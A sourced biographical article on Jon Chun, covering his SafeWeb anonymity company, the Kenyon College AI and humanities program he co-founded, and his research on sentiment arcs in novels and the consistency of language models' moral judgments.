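# Jon Chun: from technology entrepreneur to AI and humanities researcher at Kenyon College

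## Career in technology before Kenyon College

Jon Chun is an engineer who teaches and researches artificial intelligence at Kenyon College, a liberal arts college in Ohio. He works in the digital humanities, which uses computational methods to study literature, history, art and other cultural material. Much of his recent research concerns large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and write by predicting text. Earlier in his career he worked in industry, and in 2000 he co-founded SafeWeb, a California company that ran a free service for browsing the web anonymously. The CIA's venture fund invested in SafeWeb, and the security firm Symantec bought it in 2003 for $26 million.

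Chun or his employer wrote much of what is public about his life before Kenyon. SafeWeb is the exception, because newspapers, the trade press and two critical security researchers covered it at the time. Later accounts can be checked against that coverage.

### Education and first jobs

Kenyon College lists two degrees for Chun, a Bachelor of Science from the University of California, Berkeley (1989) and a Master of Science from the University of Texas at Austin (1995). His CV gives the field of both as electrical engineering and computer science, and adds biomedical engineering and a focus on cognitive science to the Texas degree. Chun also reports a research fellowship at the University of Iowa's medical college, where he says he worked on gene therapy and electronic health records, and a course in technical Japanese through MIT. He is the only source for both. His 2024 profile on GitHub,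 a code-sharing site, describes the fellowship as "in medical school", but neither the profile nor the CV lists a medical degree.

Chun is also the only source for his jobs before SafeWeb, and he gives no dates for them. He was a research programmer at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, worked in financial reporting in Tokyo, adapted Dell's products for Japan, and analyzed Japanese patents for SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers. He was also chief technology officer of Latin eVentures, a start-up that by his account raised $8 million, and ran information technology at Matrix Absence Management. His CV gives his title at Matrix as director of IT, but on GitHub he describes himself as chief information officer of an unnamed "return to work firm" in Silicon Valley, which is probably the same employer.

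### SafeWeb's free service

According to a 2002 profile in a Caltech alumni newspaper, the idea for SafeWeb dated from theoretical physicist Stephen Hsu's years as an assistant professor at Yale. He and some colleagues had tried out hackers' tools and seen how easily a stranger could read unencrypted traffic. Hsu, Chun and a third partner founded the company in Oakland in April 2000 and opened the service to the public that October. The service was free, and the company planned to fund it through advertising.

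When someone visits a website directly, the site receives their IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, and whoever runs the network in between, such as an employer or a government, can see which site they are visiting. SafeWeb put its own servers between the user and the site. Martin and Schulman's *Deanonymizing Users of the SafeWeb Anonymizing Service* (2002) describes the process. The user typed an address into a form on SafeWeb's site, and the browser opened a connection to SafeWeb encrypted with SSL, the standard encryption for web pages. SafeWeb's server fetched the page, changed every link, image and script address to point back to SafeWeb, and sent the page to the user. If it missed an address, the browser would contact that site directly and reveal the user's IP address. The destination site therefore received SafeWeb's IP address instead of the user's,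 and anyone running a firewall along the way could see only encrypted traffic to SafeWeb. Users didn't have to install anything, so they could use the service from a library or a cyber café.

Users had to trust SafeWeb, which could see everything they did. The company kept its logs for a week, and Hsu told Caltech that it regularly gave law enforcement agencies the information they requested about alleged threats and credit-card fraud.

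SafeWeb ran at a single address, which made it easy to block. *Small Start-Up Helps the CIA To Mask Its Moves on the Web* (King, 2001), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Saudi Arabia cut off access in November 2000, a month after the launch. SafeWeb responded with Triangle Boy, a free program that volunteers ran on their own PCs. Reason's *Triangle Boy Howdy* (2002) explains how it worked. A user in China contacted a volunteer's computer, whose address the censors did not yet know. That computer forwarded the request to SafeWeb, which encrypted the page and sent it back to the user disguised as traffic from the volunteer. The Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, agreed to a $30,000 pilot with 12 Triangle Boy machines so that Chinese readers could reach its site. eWeek's *Anonymous Surfing Service Gets Eighty-Sixed* (2001) reports that by September 2001 a filtering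 company, 8e6 Technologies, had announced that it could intercept Triangle Boy.

Reporters gave Hsu most of the credit for this. King quoted nobody else from the company, and Reason called Triangle Boy Hsu's "brainchild". None of these accounts shows how the founders divided the engineering, though Chun lists two patents from the SafeWeb work under his name.

### The CIA's venture fund and the title of CEO

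In-Q-Tel is a venture fund that the CIA set up around 1999 to find useful commercial technology. In an announcement that In-Q-Tel (2001) posted on 14 February 2001, SafeWeb described its deal with In-Q-Tel, signed the previous November, as an "arms-length, pure licensing agreement". SafeWeb would build a privacy product to In-Q-Tel's specifications and deliver it in two phases. In-Q-Tel took no board seat or equity stake, but it received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The announcement lists Chun as co-founder and president, and Hsu as co-founder and CEO.

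On his CV, Chun calls the deal In-Q-Tel's "first security investment". "Investment" is hard to reconcile with "pure licensing", but people at SafeWeb were already using the word in 2001. Chun described the fund as "a very minority investor" in remarks repeated early the next year in Computerworld's *SafeWeb switches secure extranet hardware*. Sandra Song, the company's spokeswoman, put the sum at $1 million, including $250,000 to license technology, in Reuters' *SafeWeb shuts free anonymous Web service* (2001). It is unclear what the other $750,000 bought; it may have paid for development work or for the warrants. Chun is the only source for the claim that this was In-Q-Tel's first security investment.

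Chun became CEO of SafeWeb in January 2002, although his CV lists him as "President & CEO (2000–2003)". Hsu was CEO in February 2001 and still held the post that July, when he spoke at Def Con, a hackers' conference; *Back in the day* (Hsu, 2012) reprints the abstract with his title. Caltech reported within months of the change that Hsu had returned full-time to the University of Oregon after a year's leave and stayed on as chairman of the board, and that Chun had become CEO. The Caltech profile seems to contain at least one error, since it describes Hsu's two co-founders as former Yale doctoral students and Chun lists no Yale degree. But a press release of 4 February (SafeWeb, 2002) also calls Chun "president and CEO", and Chun writes on GitHub that he "took over as CEO to pivot the company". He was therefore CEO for a little under two of SafeWeb's three and a half years, and the CV combines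 two successive titles.

### How large the service was

Kenyon College describes SafeWeb as "the world's largest privacy and anonymity platform", a claim that began with the company. By March 2001 SafeWeb was calling itself the most widely used online privacy service in the world, and its February 2002 press releases ended by saying it had built "the world's largest online privacy network". No outside measurement supports either version, but the claim is plausible for 2001. Reuters put SafeWeb's users at hundreds of thousands, while Anonymizer.com, a rival that charged $50 a year, had 20,000 active subscribers. However, a free service like SafeWeb naturally draws more people than a paid one, and the user count presumably came from SafeWeb.

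The usage figures are harder to compare because their units differ. In July 2001 Hsu said people used the service about 100 million times a month, or some 3.3 million times a day. Martin and Schulman give a peak of over 3 million page views a day, which is consistent with Hsu's figure. Chun's CV lists 2 billion "transactions" in eight months, or more than 8 million a day. All three figures can be right if a transaction is any single request to the server, since one page view may trigger many requests for images and scripts, but Chun does not define the term.

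Later accounts also give a shorter period than the February 2002 release, in which Chun described the technology as "field-tested worldwide over two billion times in the past year and a half". The free service ran for about thirteen months. Even at 3 million page views every day, the total would be roughly 1.2 billion, so the 2 billion must count something smaller than pages. The 2002 version is safer to repeat because it dates from the time.

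### From free browsing to corporate access

SafeWeb stopped its free privacy service on 14 November 2001, according to Smith's *SafeWeb dumps free online privacy service*. "The ad model does not work," Song told Reuters. Hsu blamed the cost of bandwidth. Chun said the company had "economic constraints on how much philanthropy we can do".

Because the closure came two months after the attacks of 11 September, some observers suspected that the CIA had pressured SafeWeb, which Chun denied. Other evidence favors the financial explanation. Zero-Knowledge Systems, a Montreal company, had announced in October that it was ending its paid anonymity network. SafeWeb had licensed its consumer technology to PrivaSec in August, before the attacks, and Song said that the company had known earlier in the year that it would be "shifting gears". In response to users' protests, SafeWeb offered in December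 to reconsider, perhaps with a monthly fee, but Computerworld found in early 2002 that the service had not returned.

As CEO, Chun had to sell the same technology to businesses. SafeWeb launched its first business product, a network appliance called the SEA Tsunami, on 4 February 2002 at prices from $15,000. The free service had been a proxy through which users could reach any site on the web. The appliance sat at the edge of a company's network and let employees, suppliers or clients reach the company's internal applications over an encrypted connection. Companies usually gave outsiders such access through a virtual private network, or VPN, which needed special software on each user's machine. SafeWeb's selling point was that its users needed only an ordinary browser. The business version also didn't have to keep users anonymous, which had been the hardest part of the consumer service, because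 people who log in to an employer's network don't expect anonymity there.

### The security study

Eight days after that launch, David Martin of Boston University and Andrew Schulman of the Privacy Foundation released their analysis of the consumer service, which they later published in the proceedings of a 2002 conference of USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers. McCullagh (2002), in *SafeWeb's Holes Contradict Claims*, reported the analysis for Wired the day it was released and contrasted its findings with the company's promise of "complete privacy".

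Martin and Schulman argued that SafeWeb's goals were incompatible. It wanted to hide its users' identity, show every page as its designers intended, and require no software on the user's machine. The obstacle was JavaScript, the language of the small programs that run inside web pages. These programs can write and run new code, so a filter that inspects them in advance cannot detect everything they will do. SafeWeb chose to clean scripts in transit. Removing all scripts would have broken many pages, and asking users to install a component that blocked all traffic except traffic to SafeWeb would have excluded people in libraries and cyber cafés who had no right to install anything.

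SafeWeb's filter removed code that matched a list of known dangers and let through code it did not recognize. Martin and Schulman thought this was backwards, because a secure filter admits only what its designers know to be harmless. Their attacks also succeeded in SafeWeb's stricter "paranoid" mode. They estimated that they had spent three to four days developing the attacks.

A hostile website could learn a visitor's IP address and also collect the cookies (small records that sites use to recognize returning users) of every site the person had visited through SafeWeb, because SafeWeb stored them all together. It could then follow the person's browsing for the rest of the session. Without SafeWeb, an attacker would have needed a serious browser bug to do this. Martin and Schulman judged that people behind national firewalls ran the greatest risk, since their governments already watched network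 traffic and had reason to identify people who evaded the censors. They also wrote that SafeWeb had known of the weaknesses since at least May 2001. That October, the company was still telling users in its FAQ that warnings about JavaScript were false.

Near the end of the paper, Martin and Schulman quoted Chun telling a Computerworld reporter that SafeWeb's technology had passed the CIA's "stringent review process" and calling this "a very significant seal of approval". They expressed surprise that such prominent reviewers had not objected to the weaknesses. Their findings make the remark look bad, but it may have been accurate in a narrow sense. According to King, the CIA wanted a customized Triangle Boy for its own staff and contacts, so the reviewers may have paid little attention to how the free site handled hostile scripts. In the quoted passage, Chun did not explain what the review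 had covered. Either way, the approval was little evidence that ordinary users were safe.

SafeWeb replied to Martin and Schulman in January 2002, after reading a draft of their paper. It said that the consumer service was no longer running, that it would try to fix the problems if the service came back, that the problems were unlikely to matter in the corporate market, and that it had no evidence of widespread attacks. The lack of evidence meant little, because the attacks ran in the user's browser and gave no visible sign, so SafeWeb had little chance of noticing them. SafeWeb responded publicly on 13 February in a release, *SafeWeb Addresses Vulnerability in Consumer Privacy Technology* (Song, 2002), where Chun thanked the researchers, said that "security is a process", and promised a patch for PrivaSec and the other licensees. The patch let people use the service with JavaScript switched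 off, which had been impossible before. Users could now choose safety over having pages display accurately, one of the compromises that Martin and Schulman had proposed. Their attacks still worked on PrivaSec's trial version when they finished the paper.

### The sale to Symantec and after

Symantec announced on 20 October 2003 that it would buy SafeWeb for $26 million in cash. Fisher (2003), in *Symantec Acquires SSL VPN Vendor*, described SafeWeb as a small vendor in a new and crowded market. The prices support this description, since two weeks earlier NetScreen Technologies had bought Neoteris, another maker of browser-based access products, for $265 million. According to Chun's CV, SafeWeb had raised $11 million in venture capital, and the price was 35 times its trailing revenue. If so, its revenue in the preceding year was only about $740,000, and Symantec was paying mainly for technology.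 That fits Symantec's stated plan to sell the appliance on its own in early 2004 and then build the technology into its existing security gateway.

Chun joined Symantec as a director of development and, by his own account, launched the renamed product within a quarter and under budget. He left in 2004. He lists two patents under Symantec's name, from 2010 and 2011, one on the secure manipulation of data and one on encrypted communication with a server.

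From 2005 to 2007, Chun was an entrepreneur in residence at Berkeley's College of Engineering, though his CV is again the only source for this. Apart from the patents, neither the CV nor his GitHub profile has a dated entry between 2007 and 2016, when he and the literary scholar Katherine Elkins began their AI program at Kenyon.

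## Building an AI and humanities program at Kenyon

### When the program began

Kenyon College says Chun and Elkins founded an AI curriculum for humanities students and the research lab now called the AI CoLab in 2016. In a timeline on GitHub, Chun writes that he proposed such a curriculum in March 2005, in connection with a grant from the Kauffman Foundation, and worked out a detailed version in August 2015. He lists nothing for 2016. In March 2017 he led a Kenyon team at a hackathon, and that August the college supported the first course, "Programming Humanity".

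Kenyon College's *Programming Humanity* appears to be the earliest news story about the program. It is undated, but one student in it was in the class of 2018, so the course was running by spring 2018 at the latest, which fits Chun's date. The writer called the course "experimental" and introduced Chun as Visiting Instructor of Humanities. On her CV, Elkins dates the curriculum to 2016 but the lab, originally the KDH AI Collaboratory, to 2017. She and Chun most likely planned the program in 2016 and began teaching it a year later. All the evidence for 2016 comes from later statements by the founders and the college, and Chun's timeline contains at least one wrong date. He places the launch of Symantec's version of the SafeWeb appliance in May 2003, five months before Symantec announced it was buying SafeWeb.

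Elkins had taught literature at Kenyon since 2002, and the two divided the teaching by expertise. In a week on social media, Elkins might lead a discussion of the ethical questions, and Chun would then run a lab in which students wrote a small program to display a live stream of Twitter posts. Students could then imagine how a programmer might build large numbers of bots to spread propaganda. Chun calls himself the program's "sole technical advisor". He writes that it had no budget for hardware, software or support staff, so he chose free and open-source tools. A three-year National Endowment for the Humanities professorship did support Elkins's work on the program.

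### What Kenyon means by human-centered AI

Kenyon College's approach to human-centered AI starts from the question "what should be left to humans?" Many people in computing instead use the term for a design philosophy in which engineers should build reliable, safe systems that suit the people who use them. In *Learning Objectives by Activity*, the schedule for a course that takes this design approach, students build quick AI prototypes and plan user tests in the first week.

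Elkins gave an example in Sahutske's *On the record* (2026), an interview in Kenyon's student newspaper. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School has found that AI systems sometimes diagnose patients better without a human than with one. A designer might respond by improving how doctors and the software work together. Elkins asked whether people should still insist on involving a doctor if that makes the diagnosis worse. User testing can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what people value besides accuracy.

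Kenyon seems to have adopted the phrase "AI digital humanities" after the courses began. An older Kenyon web page, *digital humanities*, describes "Programming Humanity" and "A.I. for the Humanities" as digital humanities courses, meant to "augment — rather than replace" traditional scholarship. In 2023 Chun and Elkins used "AI digital humanities", or AI DH, as the name for their combination of AI methods and humanities questions. Chun says that to the best of their knowledge they coined the term.

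### The courses and the many-model approach

The courses belong to the Integrated Program in Humane Studies (IPHS), which dates from 1975 and is Kenyon's oldest interdisciplinary program. Kenyon describes a sequence of three courses and a capstone. The introductory course, IPHS 200, is still called "Programming Humanity" and has no prerequisites. Each week pairs a topic in computing with a humanistic question, such as databases with surveillance, or programming languages with the theory that a person's language shapes how they think. Students learn data analysis and Python programming.

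In IPHS 300, "AI for Humanity", Chun and Elkins teach what they call the many-model approach, in which students work with several kinds of AI and learn to choose one that suits their question. Some older systems follow rules that people wrote, so their behavior is predictable. Machine learning systems infer their own rules from data, often using traditional statistics. Large language models also learn from data, but Elkins told Sahutske that they are too big for anyone to fully understand or predict. She added that the older kinds still do better on some problems.

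For a capstone project titled "Black Box Karl Marx", one student compared what GPT-2 and GPT-3, successive models from OpenAI, wrote about *Das Kapital*. Comparing two models is a basic check against mistaking one model's quirks for a general fact about how AI handles Marx, although two models from the same company are a narrow sample.

IPHS 400, "Frontiers in Generative AI", is the most technical course. Chun planned it for fall 2024 under the number IPHS 391. Students complete four projects:

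- a chatbot with its own personality and memory;
- a system that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings;
- an application that looks up outside documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question;
- a simulation in which several AI agents carry out a complex task together.

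Kenyon says that IPHS 200 and 300, which combine programming with the humanities, prepare students for its most advanced AI course. But the listed prerequisite is either IPHS 200 or COMP 118, an ordinary computing course, so a student could take the advanced course without having taken either IPHS 200 or 300. Students also pay for subscriptions to commercial AI services, normally no more than $150 a semester, and those who can't afford this can ask for other arrangements.

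In the capstone, IPHS 484, students spend a semester on a project of their own. Recent projects include a study of 17,000 ChatGPT conversations and an investigation of private equity's effect on healthcare.

### The argument for an AI DH curriculum

Chun and Elkins argued for the program in *The Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* (*International Journal of Humanities and Arts Computing*, 2023). According to the abstract on Chun's GitHub, AI threatens to worsen three longstanding crises: the troubles of higher education and the humanities, the lack of diversity in computer science and technology, and the wider social and economic harm that new technologies can cause. The article proposes AI DH as a response to all three and describes two sample courses in detail.

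The promised benefits for the humanities are new research and graduates who are better prepared for the world they enter. The research is easy to document, since students have used these methods on novels, court opinions and political speeches. The evidence about careers is thinner. In *Written in Code*, a spring 2026 feature in Kenyon's alumni magazine, Peterson interviewed Raul Romero, a product manager at eBay, and Abby Foster, who has used AI to extract searchable text from scanned records at the National Gallery of Art. Both credited the IPHS courses. Their accounts are persuasive about their own careers, but alumni magazines tend to feature graduates who have done well, and two examples can't show how the other graduates fared.

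Chun and Elkins argue that an AI digital humanities curriculum can engage students whom conventional science and technology courses have served poorly, citing figures on who enrolled.

Their answer to the social and economic crisis is civic education that teaches all students, including those who will never work in technology, enough about AI to help decide how society uses it. A companion blog post develops this point. In *The Evolution of AI*, Chun and Elkins (2023) write that before people choose values for machines, they must agree, as far as they can, on which values humans share. They call this the "human-human alignment dilemma". If they are right, engineers can't solve the problem alone, and people trained in ethics, history and politics can help. But a course can only teach students to argue well about values. It is much harder to tell whether that brings a society closer to agreement,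 and the enrollment figures don't measure this.

### What the enrollment figures can show

Chun reports that enrollment rose from 20 students in 2017 to 120 in 2022 and that the share of women rose from 18% to 61% between 2017 and 2021. About 90% of the students majored outside STEM, a figure he attributes to Kenyon's institutional research office. He also reports that no students dropped out and all passed.

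If these figures are right, a programming course can attract large numbers of humanities and social science students, even when it earns no credit toward the college's STEM computing major. ChatGPT can't have caused the growth, because OpenAI released it in late November 2022, after students had enrolled for that fall.

According to an early Kenyon news story, the first course had 30 students, but Chun counts 20. In a class of either size, 18% is only four or five women, so one or two more would have changed the starting percentage noticeably. Chun doesn't explain what the 120 covers. He estimated that "Programming Humanity" had 78 students in fall 2022, when the program was also offering newer courses, so part of the increase probably came from adding courses.

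The 61% figure is from spring 2022. Chun estimated that women made up 47% of the "Programming Humanity" class that fall. That is still far above 18%, but it suggests that 61% was a high point, or at least that the share varied by term and course. Chun's CV lists "61% women, 13% Black" together, as if both figures described the same group of students, but the 13% comes from the fall 2022 class, where it represented ten people.

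The figures would be more informative if compared with Kenyon's student body as a whole and with its conventional introductory programming course over the same years. Most students at a liberal arts college may major outside STEM anyway, which would make the 90% figure less striking. Chun offers only one comparison, that Hispanic participation was "often at or above college averages". Without the others, readers can't separate the effect of the curriculum from rising interest in AI, the appeal of two particular teachers, or a convenient time slot.

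None of these numbers measures learning, either. A pass rate of 100% may mean everyone learned the material or the instructors graded leniently. Researchers could test students' programming and reasoning about AI at the start and end of term, and give the same tests to students in another course. *Learning AI Without a STEM Background* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Johnson, 2026) uses quantitative and qualitative evidence to evaluate a Notre Dame program for non-STEM undergraduates and adult learners. It also observes that most AI education still targets students with STEM preparation, which supports Chun and Elkins's view that other students need courses too.

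### Downloads and the claim to be first

Chun cites the success of the students' research archive as independent confirmation of the quality of their work. Kenyon credits him with mentoring more than 400 student projects, "downloaded over 107,000 times in 198 countries". The downloads are of student projects on Digital Kenyon, the college's online repository, not of Chun's own papers. They also come from fewer than 400 projects. Peterson found that students had posted nearly 200 since 2018, with 99,000 downloads in total, or about 500 per project. That is a lot for undergraduate work, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the project or found it sound.

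Kenyon also calls the program "the world's first human-centered AI curriculum", a claim that depends heavily on the definition. The humanities faculty at Utrecht University in the Netherlands coordinates a bachelor's degree in AI that was in its 35th year when the faculty drafted a position paper on "Humane AI". Humanities scholars were thus helping to run an AI degree decades before Kenyon's first course. Kenyon could still claim to be first under a narrower definition, as a program that teaches AI through humanistic questions from the start.

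The claim that Kenyon was early is easier to defend. In 2021, the National Humanities Center, a US research institute, began bringing together faculty from fifteen institutions to design courses on AI ethics. According to *AI Toolkit* (2025), the faculty first taught those courses in 2023–24, six years after "Programming Humanity" began.

Outside attention has not yet tested either claim. Kenyon says that Forbes "profiled" the program as a model for human-centered AI education, but it also describes the same November 2025 article as an interview with Elkins. Peterson wrote for Kenyon's own magazine. The 2023 article has received some scholarly attention, and Elkins lists the mathematician Terence Tao among those who have cited it, but citing the article does not evaluate the courses.

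### Chun's present post and Archival Intelligence

Chun is still a Visiting Instructor of Humanities, the title he held when the first course ran, and is also an affiliated scholar in scientific computing. Elkins directs IPHS and co-directs the AI CoLab with Chun. Students can apply to join the CoLab's research after taking two of the AI courses. Humanities students rarely get this kind of opportunity, which is common in the sciences. Chun and Elkins also run Human-Centered AI Lab, Inc., an Ohio nonprofit that Elkins dates to 2024.

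The lab's largest current project is "Archival Intelligence". Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, chose it as one of 23 projects from more than 600 applications to its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute. The award is worth up to $330,000 over 18 months, according to Kenyon College's announcement *Kenyon Receives Major Gift for AI Work that Advances the Humanities*, which the local news site Knox Pages reprinted in December 2025. Chun and Elkins are working on the project with scholars from Columbia University, Berklee College of Music and Louisiana State University.

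They want to give small archives a free system that needs only a smartphone. An archivist would photograph a fragile document, and AI would digitize it, restore damaged parts and help with privacy and copyright questions. The system would also connect material across languages and formats, so a researcher could follow a melody from a handwritten score to a later recording. The test case is New Orleans, including the New Orleans Jazz Museum's collection. This is a demanding test because the materials range from newspapers to sound recordings, and some are in Creole and Cajun French, for which AI models have little training data.

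On his CV, Chun describes himself as "PI & AI Architect" (a PI, or principal investigator, leads a funded project), but Kenyon College lists Elkins as PI and Chun as co-PI. People at Kenyon use the titles loosely. Elkins told Sahutske that she and Chun "are principal investigators", and Peterson used both titles for Chun in the same article. Kenyon's listing is more specific, so "co-PI" is the safer description.

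WYSU's *Could artificial intelligence save endangered archives?* (2026), an Ohio Newsroom radio feature, describes the team's first meeting in January 2026, where Chun filled a whiteboard as students asked questions. The team was still working out its plan at the time. Project assistant Hannah Sussman said jazz experts would constantly check the system's work for errors and invented details.

Those checks matter because if a model fills a torn passage with plausible words the author never wrote, the archive may be worse off than if the gap had been left. The risk is greatest in languages the model handles poorly. But expert checking takes time, which small archives lack, and Elkins hopes to cut years of research to minutes. The system will be useful to small archives only if it can show which passages need a person's attention. As of summer 2026, Kenyon listed the project as under way and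 had reported no results. The grant runs until about mid-2027.

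## Experiments on stories and on the ethical judgments of language models

Chun and Elkins began their joint research with novels and later turned to the moral judgments of language models. Neither subject has an agreed set of correct answers, since people disagree about the mood of a chapter or whether a poor man may steal to save his child. Most of their experiments therefore measure agreement, either among many models or among one model's answers to differently worded versions of the same question.

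### Turning a novel into a curve

Sentiment analysis automatically scores text as positive or negative. In 2019 Elkins and Chun asked whether it could reveal structure in a novel with little plot. Chun (2021) reports in *SentimentArcs* that, on long texts, the available tools sometimes matched an expert's reading and were sometimes far off, with no way to tell in advance which would happen. He therefore designed SentimentArcs to run many models on the same book. He is the paper's only author, but Elkins chose the 25 books, which range from the *Odyssey* to Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, and checked the results as a literary scholar.

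The method works in five steps:

1. Chun cleans the text and splits it into lines. *A Christmas Carol* has 1,399 and *The Portrait of a Lady* has 13,258.
2. Each of 34 models scores every line.
3. He puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's average for the book and dividing by its standard deviation. The curve then shows whether a passage is brighter or darker than the rest of the book, but it can't show whether one novel is sadder than another.
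4. He smooths each curve with a moving average that covers 10% of the book, which removes line-by-line noise.
5. At each point he takes the median of the 34 curves. This consensus curve serves as a "synthetic ground truth", and he ranks the models by how close they come to it.

Chun used many models because each type has its own weakness. The simplest models look up words in a dictionary of emotional terms, so anyone can see how they reached a score, but they miss irony and sarcasm. Neural networks use context, but they learn from short labeled texts. Chun trained several of his on 50,000 film reviews, and a model that works well on reviews may not work well on Virginia Woolf's writing.

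If most of the models show a dip at the same point, the dip probably doesn't come from one model's quirks, but the models can still share a mistake. Thirteen of the 34 rely on dictionaries, some of which overlap. Chun favored these models because they are easy to explain, but a group of nearly identical models pulls the median toward its own results. Two dictionary models, AFINN and Syuzhet, came closest to the median for nearly every book, partly because of how he built the median.

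The models disagreed most about Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. In Elkins's judgment, a large neural network that often departed from the consensus handled it best. According to the paper's subtitle, advanced models "can struggle" to find narrative arcs. The best evidence for this is Elkins's reading, because a model's distance from the median can reflect either an error or a better reading. In a stronger test, several independent readers would mark a novel's turning points before seeing any curve. Chun accepts that the method needs a human expert, especially for difficult books.

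### Whether computers can write literature

In 2020, the year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Elkins and Chun published *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?* in the *Journal of Cultural Analytics*, with Elkins as first author. In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine's words from a person's. Elkins and Chun found that GPT-3 could imitate an author's style and write plausible philosophical prose, yet sometimes failed at much simpler language tasks. This was early evidence that a model could learn style from examples, without anyone writing rules for it. But a passage can sound like a particular author without being part of a coherent story.

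The literary scholar Angus Fletcher argued in the journal *Narrative* in 2021 that computers will never read or write literature, and offered what he called a logical proof. Stories depend on cause and effect, because a reader keeps asking why something happened and what might follow. Fletcher held that a computer's processor performs only symbolic logic, which can express that two things are equal or go together but not that one causes the other. He concluded that no computer program could follow or invent a story.

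Chun and Elkins replied in the same journal in 2022. They objected that Fletcher's account suited older, rule-based AI better than systems such as GPT-3, which learn from data. The dispute is about whether a limit on a machine's parts also limits what the parts can do together, and usually it doesn't. A processor that only adds and compares numbers can still simulate how one billiard ball sets another moving, and people can follow a plot even though no single brain cell can. This is a serious problem for a proof of impossibility, but it would take experiments to show that GPT-3 understood causes.

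### The first audit of moral reasoning

In an ethics-based audit, researchers put moral dilemmas to an AI model and analyze its decisions and stated reasons. Chun and Elkins (2024) describe such an audit in *Informed AI Regulation*. In mid-2023, they gave eight models 14 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and war. Each model had to list the relevant factors, weight them and choose between two actions. Chun and Elkins judged GPT-4's reasoning the most sophisticated. They also worried that models were inclined to obey military orders that might be illegal, but the evidence is thin, since GPT-4 favored obedience with only 51% confidence and two other models were evenly split. One of a philosophy journal's two reviewers recommended publishing the paper with minor changes, while the other rejected it, mainly on the grounds that language models cannot reason.

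### The same dilemma in four wordings

A single answer is weak evidence of a model's values if the model changes its answer when the question is reworded. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether models do this by putting the same 14 dilemmas to 23 models. Eight were American commercial models, seven were Chinese commercial models, and eight were small models that Elkins and Chun call open-source. "Open-weight" is more exact, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Elkins is the first author of this paper and of a companion paper on 16 models.

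Each model read a dilemma and a proposed decision, then answered "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun worded each proposal four ways and ran each wording 30 times. They report 39,975 valid decisions, which must include some extra runs, because 23 models, 14 dilemmas, four wordings and 30 repetitions make only 38,640.

They then classified every answer as endorsing or rejecting the act. Agreeing that a man should rob a store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. For each model and dilemma, the Syntactic Variation Index (SVI) is the highest endorsement rate across the four wordings minus the lowest. An SVI of 0 means wording made no difference, and 1 means a complete reversal. The index measures only consistency, so a model that always endorses robbery scores 0, as does one that always rejects it.

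In one dilemma from the companion paper, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store where he has just worked. The table uses this dilemma to illustrate the wordings, but the percentages are averages for four small open-weight models over all 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Answer counted as endorsing the act | Endorsement rate | Share of "disagree" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
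| He should rob the store | Agree | 24% | 76% |
| He should not rob the store | Disagree | 77% | 77% |
| He should save his daughter even if that means robbing the store | Agree | 31% | 69% |
| He should not save his daughter if that means robbing the store | Disagree | 100% | 100% |

Endorsement ranges from 24% to 100%, a swing of 0.76.

Across all 23 models, Elkins and Chun found a mean SVI of 0.52. About 45% of model-dilemma pairs reached 0.5, their threshold for high fragility, and only 13% fell below 0.2, their threshold for robustness. Consistency varied considerably by dilemma. Models were nearly consistent on one about patient confidentiality and much less so on the robbery. The small open-weight models averaged 0.81, against 0.36 for each commercial group, which is the basis for the finding that open-source models are 2.2 times more fragile. Elkins and Chun attribute the gap to commercial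 developers' greater investment in alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

### Why "disagree" is not an endorsement

The conversion of answers into votes is flawed because someone who rejects "he should not rob the store" doesn't necessarily think he should rob it. They may think that robbery is permissible but not required, that it depends on the details, or that neither choice is acceptable. The wording about not saving the daughter is a bigger problem, because anyone who thinks the father should save her counts as endorsing robbery, even if they want him to find the money some other way.

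The table's "disagree" column suggests a simpler explanation of the result. The small models mostly answered "disagree" whatever the proposal, and they may be biased toward that answer. Elkins and Chun prefer another explanation, that the models may miss the word "not" and respond to "rob the store" each time. But a model that misses the "not" and answers "disagree" is rejecting robbery, and the scoring records the opposite.

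Human coding in the current version of the companion paper supports this. Two annotators read 198 responses, including 102 that the agree/disagree measure had counted as endorsements. They found that 39 of those 102 (38%) did not endorse the act, and that 25 of the 39 opposed it. The measure was least reliable for the small open-weight models. When the annotators' judgments replaced the automatic scoring, the endorsement rate under the negative wordings was between 32% and 36% in all three groups of models, so the large difference between the groups almost disappeared.

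The current version of the companion paper is more cautious than the first, from January 2026, which proposed an index much like SVI as a basis for certifying models. The current version offers its thresholds only as triggers for a company's internal review, and stresses that the models were giving opinions on proposals, not disobeying orders. It also rejects the conclusion that open-weight models in general are unsafe for giving such judgments. One reason is that openness is confounded with size, since the open-weight models in the study were also the smallest. They also ran in a compressed form on local machines.

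These corrections also apply to the 2.2 figure, because the April 2026 version of *Syntactic Framing Fragility* uses the same scoring without the human check. The figure is still evidence that the small models answered less consistently, but it doesn't show that they approve of robbery more readily or that making a model's weights public causes inconsistency.

The study did not isolate the effect of openness. The developers of several models in its Chinese commercial group, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, also publish their weights, and that group was as consistent as the American one. Model size is a more likely explanation. Elkins and Chun argue against it because they found no significant correlation between size and SVI. But their estimate was imprecise (a correlation of −0.26, with a p-value of 0.36), and most American companies don't disclose the size of their commercial models.

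### Independent tests of moral consistency

Other researchers have found similar instability by different methods. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged each post in its original form and in several altered versions. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

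How they asked for the verdict mattered as much or more. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. When the models could respond freely, with no request to assign blame, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share blaming the person telling the story fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This supports Elkins and Chun's main warning that an audit should not rely on one way of asking.

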